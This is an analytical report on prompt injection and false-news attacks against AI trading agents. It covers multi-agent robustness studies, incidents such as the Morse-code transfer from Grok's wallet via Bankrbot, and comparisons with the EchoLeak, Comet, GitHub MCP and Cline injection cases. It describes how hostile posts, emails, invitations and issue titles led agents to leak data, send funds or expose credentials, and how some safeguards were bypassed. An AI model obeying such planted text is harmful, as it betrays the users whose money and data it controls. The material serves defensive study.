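Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, on the theory that they will catch each other's mistakes. Wang and Saxena tested three such arrangements on eight stocks, giving each the same news and the same final trader. A single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs.

The best arrangement cut the rate to 9%. In it, three analysts looked at the company's finances, its price chart and market sentiment, and a fourth agent combined their views into a summary for the trader. A simple chain, from a news analyst to a risk evaluator to the trader, cut the rate to 28%. But when the three analysts debated for two rounds and the trader read the whole discussion, the rate was 74%, almost the same as for a single agent.

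Under every arrangement, the false story appeared in at least one agent's report in every run. In the two arrangements that helped, the trader received a cautious summary that weighed the story against other evidence, and usually declined to act. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a consensus. A system that rarely trades could also score well by doing nothing. The researchers checked for this by comparing each arrangement with its own normal decisions, which gave 10%, 31% and 84%. But without an attack, only one stock in eight led to a trade, so the check could have missed a small effect.

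Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, also found that organizing agents into a team reduced the damage. They fed trading agents negative posts about Apple during November 2021, with planted posts making up 15% to 75% of what the agents read. With GPT-4o-mini, a single agent's return for the month fell by 5 to 6 percentage points. The return of a team of three analysts and one coordinator fell by 0.6 to 4.4 points. Two other designs lost at most 1.3 points. In one, separate coordinators looked for reasons to buy and reasons to sell, and a third agent weighed their reports. In the other, three coordinators with overlapping duties reported to an agent that gave less weight to whichever one disagreed with the rest.

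The two designs also worked with a small Qwen model. But with that model, the standard team did no better than a single agent once planted posts made up 45% or more of what it read. Sua and colleagues tested one stock over one month and assumed that the planted posts would reach the agent. Planted posts that randomly mixed positive and negative opinions did little harm, which suggests that the danger comes from posts that consistently push in one direction.

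Na and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They gave the same three analysts' reports to four arrangements and found that the safest one depended on the model and the attacker's goal. The table shows how often false news led to the action the attacker wanted.

| Arrangement | GPT-4.1, pushed to sell | GPT-4.1, pushed to buy | Qwen3, pushed to sell | Qwen3, pushed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
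| Analysts vote, majority wins | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise their reports after reading each other's | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Reports pass along a chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent decides from all the reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The direction matters because of how voting works. With three analysts, one deceived vote loses if the other two agree with each other. But the GPT-4.1 analysts were often split. On 45% of the days counted, at least one honest analyst already voted to buy, so one deceived analyst was enough to complete a majority. When the attacker reached two of the three, the rate rose to 69%. The Qwen3 figures for buying are less certain, because that model already chose to buy on most days, which left only 45 to 106 decisions for the attacker to change.

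All four arrangements did better than a single agent when the attacker wanted the team to buy, though for Qwen3 the improvement was sometimes small. So in all three studies, dividing the work often helped, and how much it helped depended on how the agents combined their views. Letting analysts influence each other before anyone has weighed their reports seems risky. It failed in Wang and Saxena's debate, and it did badly with Qwen3 when analysts revised their reports, although this worked fairly well with GPT-4.1.

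Extra agents are also a weaker check when they all read the same material. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a simulated market in which every language-model trader received the same misleading commentary. The traders made similar mistakes, which did not cancel out. When all the traders were language models, prices strayed from the assets' true value by five to seven times the normal amount. Even in Wang and Saxena's best arrangement, the three analysts read the same feed, though from different angles. The researchers expect that requiring agreement between separate feeds would protect an agent better, but they didn't test this. Each additional check also delays the trade, which may make it less valuable.

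## Diagnosing real losses from agents that hold money

The researchers who tested trading agents could tell that planted text had changed a decision because they also ran the agent without it. After a real loss, nobody has that comparison. The owner can see that the money is gone and often where it went, but the same payment could result from a deceived model, a stolen password or a simple mistake.

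To show that prompt injection caused a loss, an investigator needs evidence that the agent read text from someone with no authority to instruct it, and that it would not have made the payment without that text. The best evidence is a record of everything the model received and every tool call it made, plus the login records of the systems around it. The public seldom sees any of these records. In four widely reported cases from 2025 and 2026, an AI system played some part in a large loss of cryptocurrency, but only one looks like prompt injection on the published evidence.

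### The transfer from Grok's wallet

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on X and replies publicly to people who tag it. Bankr is a service that lets people trade crypto by writing instructions in plain English, including in X posts that tag its account, Bankrbot. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, so Grok's account had one. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that nobody at xAI administered the wallet.

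On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB, a crypto token, from Grok's wallet to a stranger's. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet sent in morse code* gives the fullest account, in four steps:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a token that works like a membership card. It reportedly gave the wallet wider powers to transfer funds.
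2. Someone posted a message to Grok on X that contained a payment instruction in Morse code.
3. Grok's public reply put the message into plain English and tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

The attacker did not need the wallet's private key. According to Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet*, the recipient moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them almost immediately, and the attacker's X account went offline within minutes.

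Bankr's developers had seen something similar in March 2025, when Grok's replies to other users led Bankrbot to create 17 new tokens, one of which reached a market value of $30 million. The developers then stopped Bankrbot from responding to Grok, according to *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies, so that one model could not pass an injection to another. When the developers rewrote the agent, they left the rule out. An automated test that sent Bankrbot a command from Grok's account and checked that nothing happened would have caught the omission.

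After the theft, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. 0xDeployer also pointed wallet owners to three optional controls. Two limit what an API key (a credential that lets other software use an account) can do or which internet addresses can use it. These would not have stopped a command that arrived in a post on X. The third would have, because it switches off actions triggered by X replies, but somebody has to turn it on, and nobody at xAI was looking after this wallet. It is unclear whether the controls existed before the theft. CryptoSlate describes them as already available when 0xDeployer mentioned them, while BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* says that Bankr rolled them out in response.

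### Where the accounts conflict

The number of tokens is certain because every transfer on Base, the blockchain that DRB runs on, is public. Their dollar value is less certain. BeInCrypto and Live Bitcoin News both put it at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, while CryptoSlate gives a range of $155,000 to $200,000. *Incident 1556* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, uses the $200,000 figure.

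Reports also disagree about how the membership token got into the wallet. CryptoSlate writes that the attacker found it there, but BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database say the attacker sent it. If the attacker sent it, Bankr had a second flaw that let a stranger expand a wallet's powers without the owner's consent. The blockchain records who sends an NFT to whom, so an investigator could probably resolve this conflict.

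0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that Bankr would discuss the other 20% with the DRB community. CryptoSlate describes what the attacker kept as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for reporting a security flaw. The DRB Task Force calls the incident theft and says the attacker offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details. If the Task Force is right, the owners recovered most of the money because they identified the attacker, which they could not count on doing again.

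The hardest conflict to resolve is over what the original post asked Grok to do, because its author deleted it. CryptoSlate could not review the post and relied on others from around that time. It reports that Grok simply decoded the message. If so, Grok may have done only what its user asked, and Bankrbot alone mistook a stranger's words for its owner's. BeInCrypto instead says that the post told Grok to authorise a transaction, which would mean the attacker manipulated both systems.

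Bankr attributed the failure to Grok, stating that "a prompt-injection exploit got grok to issue a transfer instruction to Bankr". Bankr has an obvious interest in blaming Grok. Grok's account also described the incident as prompt injection, but this is weak evidence because a chatbot asked about its own behaviour may just repeat what people have been posting. Bankrbot acted on text that came from someone with no right to spend the money, so "prompt injection" describes the transfer as a whole even if it doesn't describe what happened inside Grok.

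### Which system supplied each link

The five links in the chain of harm help to show how the two systems combined.

| Link | Grok | Bankrbot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger can write to a source it reads | Yes, by tagging it on X | For this wallet, only through Grok's replies | Strong: both services work this way in public |
| The text reaches the model | Yes | Yes, after the rewrite removed the block | The developer's statement |
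| The model follows the text | Unclear: it may only have translated it | Yes | The transfer shows that Bankrbot acted, but the original post is gone |
| A tool can do the harm | No, it could only post | Yes, it could transfer tokens | Strong for the transfer, weaker for the role of the membership |
| Nothing outside the model stops it | Nothing stopped the reply | No limit or approval stopped the payment | Strong: the tokens moved |

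Neither system met every condition alone. Someone reviewing only Grok would have seen a chatbot that could write posts but had no payment tool. Bankrbot accepted commands for each wallet only from the X account it belonged to, so a reviewer would have found that a stranger writing to it directly could spend only from their own wallet. The theft was possible because Grok posted text at a stranger's request and Bankrbot treated whatever Grok posted as a command.

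Bankrbot checked which account had posted the command, but not who had caused the account to post it. OpenClaw made a similar mistake in the LivePI tests by labelling messages from anyone in a group chat as coming from the user.

The attacker also needed no private data, so checking for the lethal trifecta would not have revealed the danger. The two-condition test would have revealed it, but only to someone who applied the test to Grok and Bankrbot together. An owner checking an agent that can only write text should therefore find out whether any other program acts on that text.

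Even a theft from Bankr wallets may not involve a deceived model. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System After Hacker Breaches 14 Crypto Wallets* describes a separate incident in which one victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost ether from a wallet tied to an AI assistant. He saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his account, which suggested that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. An attacker with the keys can sign transfers without an AI agent.

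### AIXBT and the control panel

AIXBT is an AI agent that posts commentary on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025, it sent an attacker about 55 ether, then worth around $100,000. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), two "malicious replies" prompted the transfer. That sounds a lot like the Grok case.

But the agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, called it a "dashboard access hack" and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker reportedly got into the dashboard, a control panel for the agent, at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts telling the agent to make the transfer.

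If this is right, the commands reached the model through a channel it was supposed to obey. They could still loosely be called prompt injection, since the model followed text against its operator's wishes, but that label would point the operator towards the wrong fix. Training the model to ignore instructions in strangers' posts would not have helped, because the commands didn't arrive that way. Better login security might have kept the attacker out, and a limit on transfers could have reduced the loss whatever the cause.

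Most of the evidence for this version comes from 0rxbt, who had a reason to prefer it. AIXBT has its own token, which fell by more than 21% that day, and investors would probably find a stolen login less worrying than an agent that strangers can talk into giving away money. The Block noted that there was no detailed technical breakdown, and wrote that the attacker appeared to have coaxed the agent through a series of posts and gained unauthorised control of part of its operations.

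The team paused the dashboard, moved to new servers and changed its keys. These steps are consistent with a compromised dashboard, although a careful team might take them after any attack. A break-in through the dashboard is the most likely cause, but the published evidence doesn't independently confirm it. The dashboard's login records and queued prompts could confirm it or rule it out.

### An agent that gave away its tokens by mistake

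On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger on X a few hundred dollars' worth of a token but sent its entire holding instead. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) puts the loss at about $250,000, citing the agent's own account. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts it at $441,000. The agent's developer, Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, puts it at roughly $450,000. All three are estimates of the tokens' paper value. Public ledger data suggest the recipient made only about $40,000 by selling them.

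Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in it, an X account and the ability to trade. A stranger then created a token in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money in replies to its posts.

Then a session crashed because the name in a tool call was too long, so Pash started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent relearned its tipping habit from them, but not that it already owned 52 million tokens. When someone asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in the Solana network's currency, for an uncle's medical treatment, the agent bought around $300 worth of its token. It then checked its balance, assumed it had just bought all 52 million tokens, and sent everything. By Pash's figures, this was about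 1,500 times the intended gift.

Pash at first suspected prompt injection. A stranger's post led to the payment, and Pash believes the story about the uncle was invented, so the intended $300 gift could count as a small false-information attack. But the stranger asked for only 4 SOL. The rest of the loss came from the agent's mistake about its balance, and an honest request would have led to the same loss.

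In Pash's account, the agent understood the request but was wrong about what it owned, so clearer instructions were unlikely to have helped. Finder reports that the agent had already been told to "make no mistakes". Other accounts blur the distinction between misunderstanding the request and being wrong about what the agent owned. The OECD's entry says that the agent misinterpreted the request, and Finder says that it misread a plain-language instruction.

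Pash had the transcripts and his explanation is detailed, but it is one person's account of his own project, and he could not explain why the overlong tool name appeared. He also had something to gain from the story. The publicity generated trading fees for the agent, and he writes that its wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. An accident is still the best-supported explanation, and nothing he describes suggests that an attacker caused the crash or chose the amount.

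### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The company published its first report on 3 November. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, wrote that the scheme involved "a hijacked AI tool". A reader could easily take this to mean that hackers had used prompt injection to turn an agent against its owner. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, relays a more conventional sequence:

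- **June:** An engineer on the team that develops Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
- **September:** The attackers offered another engineer a job at a company that did not exist. As part of the interviews, he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
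- **20 October:** The attackers used his computer, together with an internal AI tool, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
- **29 October:** They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets.

In the first four minutes, the attackers took 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five wallets. They were still taking crypto nearly four hours after the first theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which gives the total in Singapore dollars. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

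The published accounts do not describe what the AI tool did on 20 October. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may have used the tool directly, with his permissions. That would be misuse of stolen access, similar to the reported break-in at AIXBT. It would be prompt injection if they had instead planted text that the tool followed while working for someone else. The published accounts contain no evidence of that, but an outsider cannot rule it out without knowing the tool's permissions and the commands it received.

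Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the internal tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other methods, including a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says "none of it required a model". He also calls the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI tools.

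The first engineer wanted to install an AI coding tool, but a tampered copy of Homebrew, a popular program for installing software, infected his computer. So even the "vibe coding" in Landymore's headline, meaning programming by telling an AI what to write, had little to do with how the theft worked.

Binance's account of the theft is preliminary. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that it is still subject to independent review and does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft. On present evidence, a series of compromised computers and stolen credentials caused the loss. The case is a good reason to restrict what a company's internal AI tools can access, but it is weak evidence about trading agents, because the AI tool did not hold the money and the attackers took it with a script.

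### What the incident record can show

All four losses involved cryptocurrency, partly because blockchains make transfers public. Anyone can confirm that the DRB left Grok's wallet, and Bankrbot announced the payment on X. But a blockchain records only the amount and addresses of a transfer, not what the model read beforehand.

Losses in brokerage accounts are much less visible. If a planted article leads an agent to buy a bad stock, the broker sees a valid order and the owner may see only a trade that went badly. Compensation is also unlikely, so there is less reason to investigate. Finder reviewed the terms of five US platforms that offer trading agents and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which covers missing assets when a US broker fails, does not cover a trade the customer never intended. The lack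 of well-documented brokerage cases is therefore weak evidence that such losses are rare.

The incident databases add less evidence than their number of entries suggests. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Grok transfer rests on two reports, from the entertainment site Dexerto and the blog of Giskard, an AI security company. Its AIXBT entry rests on a single news article (*Report 5012*). The OECD's monitor collects news automatically and marks its summaries as AI-generated. Its AIXBT entry, *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025), mentions both unauthorised dashboard access and "malicious prompts", so someone counting prompt injections could easily include a case that was probably a break-in.

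People involved in a loss may also have reasons to keep quiet. Segal notes that an employee who reports a suspected fake job interview has to admit to interviewing elsewhere. A small theft from an unknown person's agent may get no coverage, since the press favors famous names. These cases therefore cannot provide a failure rate. But the Grok transfer shows that a public post can make an agent send real money, even if the attacker has no password or private data.

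Diagnosing a loss depends largely on which records survive. Pash could reconstruct his agent's mistake because OpenClaw had saved the crashed session's transcript to disk. In the Grok case, the most important evidence was a post that the attacker could delete.

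## Comparing trading agents with email, browser and coding agents

Email, browser and coding agents also read strangers' text and can do damage, so the theft from Grok's wallet doesn't show that trading agents are more exposed. Five questions help to compare these agents: who can write what the agent reads, what the agent can do, whether anyone can undo its actions, how an attacker gains, and how soon anyone notices.

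### Email and documents: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's data. It searches the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats, along with internal websites, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's input. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but they can get text into the model's input by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs used a single email to make Copilot leak data.

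The employee only had to ask Copilot a question for which it happened to retrieve the email, without clicking on anything. The data leaked when the employee's browser loaded an image that Copilot had put in its answer. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, anything in the model's input could leak this way, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved.

Microsoft already had several safeguards. A classifier looked for injected instructions, Copilot removed external links from its answers, and a browser rule limited which sites images could load from. The researchers got past all of them. Ravia notes that the email could easily pass for instructions to the employee who received it, which made it hard for the classifier to detect.

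Aim Labs published two different accounts of whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. On a shorter page, Aim Labs says that companies could configure Copilot to ignore external email. If that setting worked as described, it should have stopped this attack, but it would also have kept Copilot from helping with messages from customers.

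Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch that May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Outsiders can't easily check this, because stealing a document by copying it leaves the original in place.

### Browser agents: Comet

A browser agent reads pages, clicks and fills in forms for its user, often in a browser where the user is already logged in to other sites. Browsers normally use the *same-origin policy* to stop code on one site from reading data on another. An agent can get around this policy by reading a page on one site and typing what it found into another. The University of Washington paper *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports tests from early 2026 in which researchers stole data across sites through OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. They also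 found the conditions for the same attack in several other products. They conclude that the policy is only as strong in these browsers as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, has one of the longest public records. Chaikin and Sahib examined it in 2025 for Brave, a company developing a rival agent. They report in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed the text of a web page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Willison (2025) quotes the relevant passage in a post of the same name.

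That October, the security company Zenity told Perplexity that attackers could also hijack Comet by sending its user a calendar invitation. The hijacked agent could open files on the user's computer and send out their contents. If the user was signed in to a password manager, the agent could also change settings or extract passwords while showing the user a harmless reply (CyberScoop, 2026).

Perplexity first patched this on 23 January 2026, but researchers bypassed the fix, and a second patch on 13 February blocked the calendar attack, according to Particle News' *Researchers detail calendar invite hijacks in agentic browsers after Comet fix* (2026). Expert Insights' *Perplexity Comet Flaws Let Attackers Hijack AI Browser, Access Password Vaults* describes the main change as a fixed rule that stops the agent from opening local files on its own. The rule applies even when the model has been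 deceived, but it covers only files, so the user's logged-in accounts need other protection. Perplexity also let companies switch the agent off on sensitive sites, and 1Password, the password manager's maker, added its own safeguards.

Other browser agents share Comet's problem. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity demonstrated hijacks of five browser agents, including products from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that the demonstrations on Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas included unauthorised purchases on Amazon, and that the flaws were still unpatched months after Zenity reported them. A hijacked browser agent with access to a shop account can therefore spend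 its user's money as well as leak their data.

### Coding agents: the GitHub MCP disclosure

Coding agents read bug reports, documentation and other people's code, much of which strangers can write. GitHub's MCP server gives an agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates how an attacker can exploit this. The researchers set up a GitHub account with a fictional owner and made-up data. It had a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They filed a hostile issue on the public one, then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues. The agent copied private information, including the owner's salary and plans to move to South America, into a public pull request.

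Claude Desktop, the program that ran the agent, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. It also argues that GitHub could not solve the problem alone, because every tool on the server worked as intended. It mainly proposes a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. An agent that has read a public issue then can't open a private repository. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but the rule is simple enough for others to copy.

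GitHub later added protections to the server. In August 2025, it began checking for passwords and other credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). This would probably not have caught the leak in the demonstration, since a salary isn't a credential. In December, it began removing invisible text from issues and pull requests by default (GitHub, 2025), but this doesn't remove visible instructions.

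The same update added an optional Lockdown mode, unrelated to the ChatGPT setting of that name. In public repositories, it shows the agent only content from people whom the owner has allowed to change the code. This is a much stronger control because it keeps most strangers' text away from the model. However, it depends on the server correctly identifying who has that permission, and Aikido (2026) found that versions up to 1.0.2 could get this wrong. Lockdown mode also doesn't suit projects that use an agent to sort bug reports from the public, because it hides those reports.

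### Coding agents: the Cline incident

Cline makes an open-source coding agent with more than 5 million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an automated job in which Claude read and sorted each new issue on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run almost any shell command on the temporary machine that ran the job. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

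Officially, the job could read the project's code but not change it, and it had no access to the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with a nightly job that had those credentials. Someone who controlled the first job could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly job to load. As with Grok and Bankrbot, a reviewer who looked only at the agent would have missed the danger.

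The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January. He followed up three times without getting an answer, then published his findings in *Clinejection* on 9 February (adnanthekhan, 2026). Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

By then, someone else had used Khan's attack. Bargury (2026, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*) searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January with an injected instruction in its title. Khan had tested his attack only on a copy of Cline's repository, but that copy was public, and Bargury thinks the attacker found it there.

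While replacing its credentials, Cline then deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript software. On 10 February, an anonymous emailer told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

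The evidence connecting the issue title to the stolen token is strong but incomplete. The archive shows the issue and when it appeared, and Khan saw signs of tampering in the nightly job a few days later. But the attacker deleted the program they had run, and Bargury could not recover it.

Cline describes the effect on users as low, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the package was unchanged. Bargury objects to the low severity rating. The harm does seem to have been small, but only because the attacker chose a mild payload. The attacker could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords from every computer that installed it.

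Cline has removed the sorting job and says any future version will have read-only access and no shell. Jobs that publish software no longer use the shared cache or a long-lived npm token that someone could steal. When Cline replaces a credential, it now tests that the old one has stopped working.

### Which of these cases harmed anyone

Researchers carried out the attacks in the EchoLeak, Comet and GitHub MCP cases, and nobody has published evidence that a criminal used those flaws first. The Cline incident was a real attack on a company and its users, though Bargury suspects the attacker was a bug hunter showing what was possible. Of the cases covered so far, the Grok transfer is the clearest example of prompt injection that cost someone money.

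That is weak evidence that trading agents are the most exposed kind, because theft on a public blockchain is hard to hide. A company whose documents leak through an assistant may never find out, and the attacker has good reason to hide the theft. The demonstrations show that such thefts were possible, but not how many happened.

### What sets trading agents apart

In each of the other cases, the owner or vendor could restrict something the agent didn't need for its job. Copilot can answer a question without loading an image from an outside site. Comet can handle a calendar invitation without opening local files, and Cline's agent could have sorted issues without a shell.

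When the main danger is data theft, the obvious defense is to restrict the agent's ability to send data out. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, calls this generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. His example is Salesforce, whose agent could leak sales leads through an image in its answers. Salesforce then stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

Such a block needs care. Salesforce already had a list of permitted image sources when researchers found the flaw, but the list included an expired domain, which the researchers registered themselves. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar problem in November 2025. Its default list of permitted sites included one where anyone can set up a page and record the requests it receives.

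Blocking the channels through which an agent could leak data helps much less with a trading agent. It can protect the owner's account records, but the owner can still lose money through an ordinary order sent to the usual broker. If the agent's purpose is to trade on news, the owner also cannot stop outside text from influencing its actions. By contrast, an email assistant can summarise a stranger's message without acting on it, and a coding agent can propose a change and leave it for a programmer to review.

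Trading agents also leave less time for a person to step in. Code can usually wait a few hours for review, but news may lose its value to a trader within seconds. This matters less for the agents people can download today. Wang and Saxena measured TradingAgents, one of the best-known open designs, at more than four minutes per decision, so its owner may not lose much by spending another minute checking the order.

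A trading agent with a wallet can also pay an attacker immediately, although one with only a brokerage account can't. Someone who steals documents still has to sell or use them, and the attacker who targeted Cline needed 20 days to get from an issue title to a published package.

Trading agents do better than the others on the last of the five questions. An owner who reads the broker's notifications can learn of a bad trade within minutes, though the notification won't show that a false story caused it. EchoLeak's victims would have had no such sign that anything had happened.

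These differences depend more on an agent's tools than on its type. A browser agent that shops can spend its user's money, as Zenity showed. Like a trading agent, an email agent that pays invoices has to let text from strangers influence what it does with money. A false invoice with the wrong bank details could lead it to pay the wrong account, even if the invoice contained no instructions to the agent.

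### When the trading agent is the safer one

Suppose a trading agent controls €500 in its own account, such as the separate one Robinhood requires. It can buy and sell shares but can't borrow, trade options, transfer money or see its owner's other accounts. If an attacker had complete control of the agent, the owner would lose at most €500, and probably much less, since the shares would keep some value.

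The losses from a coding agent that can reach publishing credentials have no comparable limit. If the altered Cline package had cost each of 4,000 people €100, the total would have been €400,000 from only eight hours of downloads of a secondary product. Khan found that the weakness also exposed the credentials for Cline's main extension, which updates automatically for many users. The owner of the trading account chose to put the €500 at risk, but most of Cline's victims would have had no say in how it set up its agent.

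Harm from trading agents can also spread, but through prices. Wang and Saxena built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents repeated decisions that real models had made in earlier tests. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run, because the agents all sold everything at about the same time. When each agent instead traded on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 did so in 97%. A single small account adds almost nothing to this danger, which becomes serious when many owners run similar agents on the same news.

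### How Wang and Saxena rate seven domains

The most systematic comparison comes from the same paper as the simulated market. Wang and Saxena rated agents in seven fields on six properties that make a hijacked or misled agent more costly:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can undo the agent's actions.
- **Hostile inputs:** outsiders routinely write what the agent reads.
- **Speed:** harm arrives before a person can review the action.
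- **Coupling:** other people or agents rely on what the agent produces.
- **Stealth:** harm looks like normal variation.
- **Model-only safety:** no outside control stands between the agent and an irreversible action.

| Property | Trading | Crypto | Software engineering | Healthcare | Law | Payments and commerce | Scientific laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | High | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
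| Hostile inputs | High | High | High | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Speed | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Coupling | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Stealth | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Model-only safety | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Trading has six high ratings, crypto has five, and software engineering has four. No other field has more than two. The paper doesn't rate email or browser agents, although it briefly discusses web agents.

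The ratings rest largely on judgement. Wang and Saxena call them "our assessment" and give a short reason for each, often with a citation, but they set no measurable threshold between high and medium. They also disclose that Claude drafted this part of the paper, including its figures and tables, under their direction. They take responsibility for the content but don't report having other experts rate the same fields as a check.

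The choice of properties also helps trading rank first. Wang and Saxena began with five traits distinctive of trading agents, then generalised them and added irreversibility and model-only safety to compare other fields. If they had started from software, they might have included the number of computers a hijacked agent can reach, and trading would probably not have ranked first on that property.

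Some of the trading ratings also fit the academic designs better than the products people use. Trading gets a high rating for model-only safety because none of the 15 designs in the study fully describes loss limits outside the model, and none of the seven with published code enforces them. But none of those seven programs can place a real order. An agent trading through a broker is subject to controls it can't override, such as the balance of a separate account. US rules also require brokers with direct market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits, although those limits mainly protect the broker and the market.

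The high rating for irreversibility is also debatable, because the owner of a share can normally sell it again, at a loss, whereas a leaked document can't be made secret again. If trading through a broker were rated medium on these two properties, it would have four high ratings, the same as software engineering. Crypto agents with their own wallets would keep all five of their high ratings, since a blockchain transfer is final and often nothing outside the model limits it.

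Comparing crypto with payments may be more useful than the overall ranking. Crypto and payment agents both send money and read text that strangers write, yet payments has the only low rating for model-only safety. Wang and Saxena explain that transaction limits, authentication and fraud checks apply to every payer, human or agent. They conclude that how much a hijacked agent can do depends more on such controls than on the field it works in.

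### The cases side by side

The trading column describes an agent that reads public news and trades without approval.

| Question | EchoLeak (email and documents) | Comet (browser) | GitHub MCP (coding) | Cline (coding) | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the input? | Anyone who can email an employee | Anyone who can send the user a calendar invitation | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone with a GitHub account | Anyone who can publish something it reads |
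| What can the agent do? | Leak anything in the model's input | Leak local files, and take over an unlocked password manager | Copy private data to a public page | Run commands that open a path to publishing credentials | Place orders, and send funds if it has a wallet |
| Can anyone undo it? | No, the data is out | Users can change passwords but not recall files | No, copies may survive deletion | Cline can withdraw a package, but users must clean their own computers | The owner can trade out of an order at the current price; a blockchain transfer is final |
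| How does an attacker gain? | By using or selling the data | By using the files and passwords | By using or selling the data | By reaching everyone who installs the software | By trading ahead of the agent, or directly from a wallet |
| How soon would anyone notice? | Possibly never | Possibly never, as the reply looks normal | When someone reads the pull request | The bad package within 8 hours, 20 days after the injection | Within minutes if the owner reads notifications, but not why it happened |
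| What was the main fix? | A patch by Microsoft | A fixed block on opening local files | One repository per session; later, an optional filter on strangers' text | Removing the agent and isolating the credentials | No equivalent: the agent needs both the news and the orders, so the owner has to limit or check the orders |
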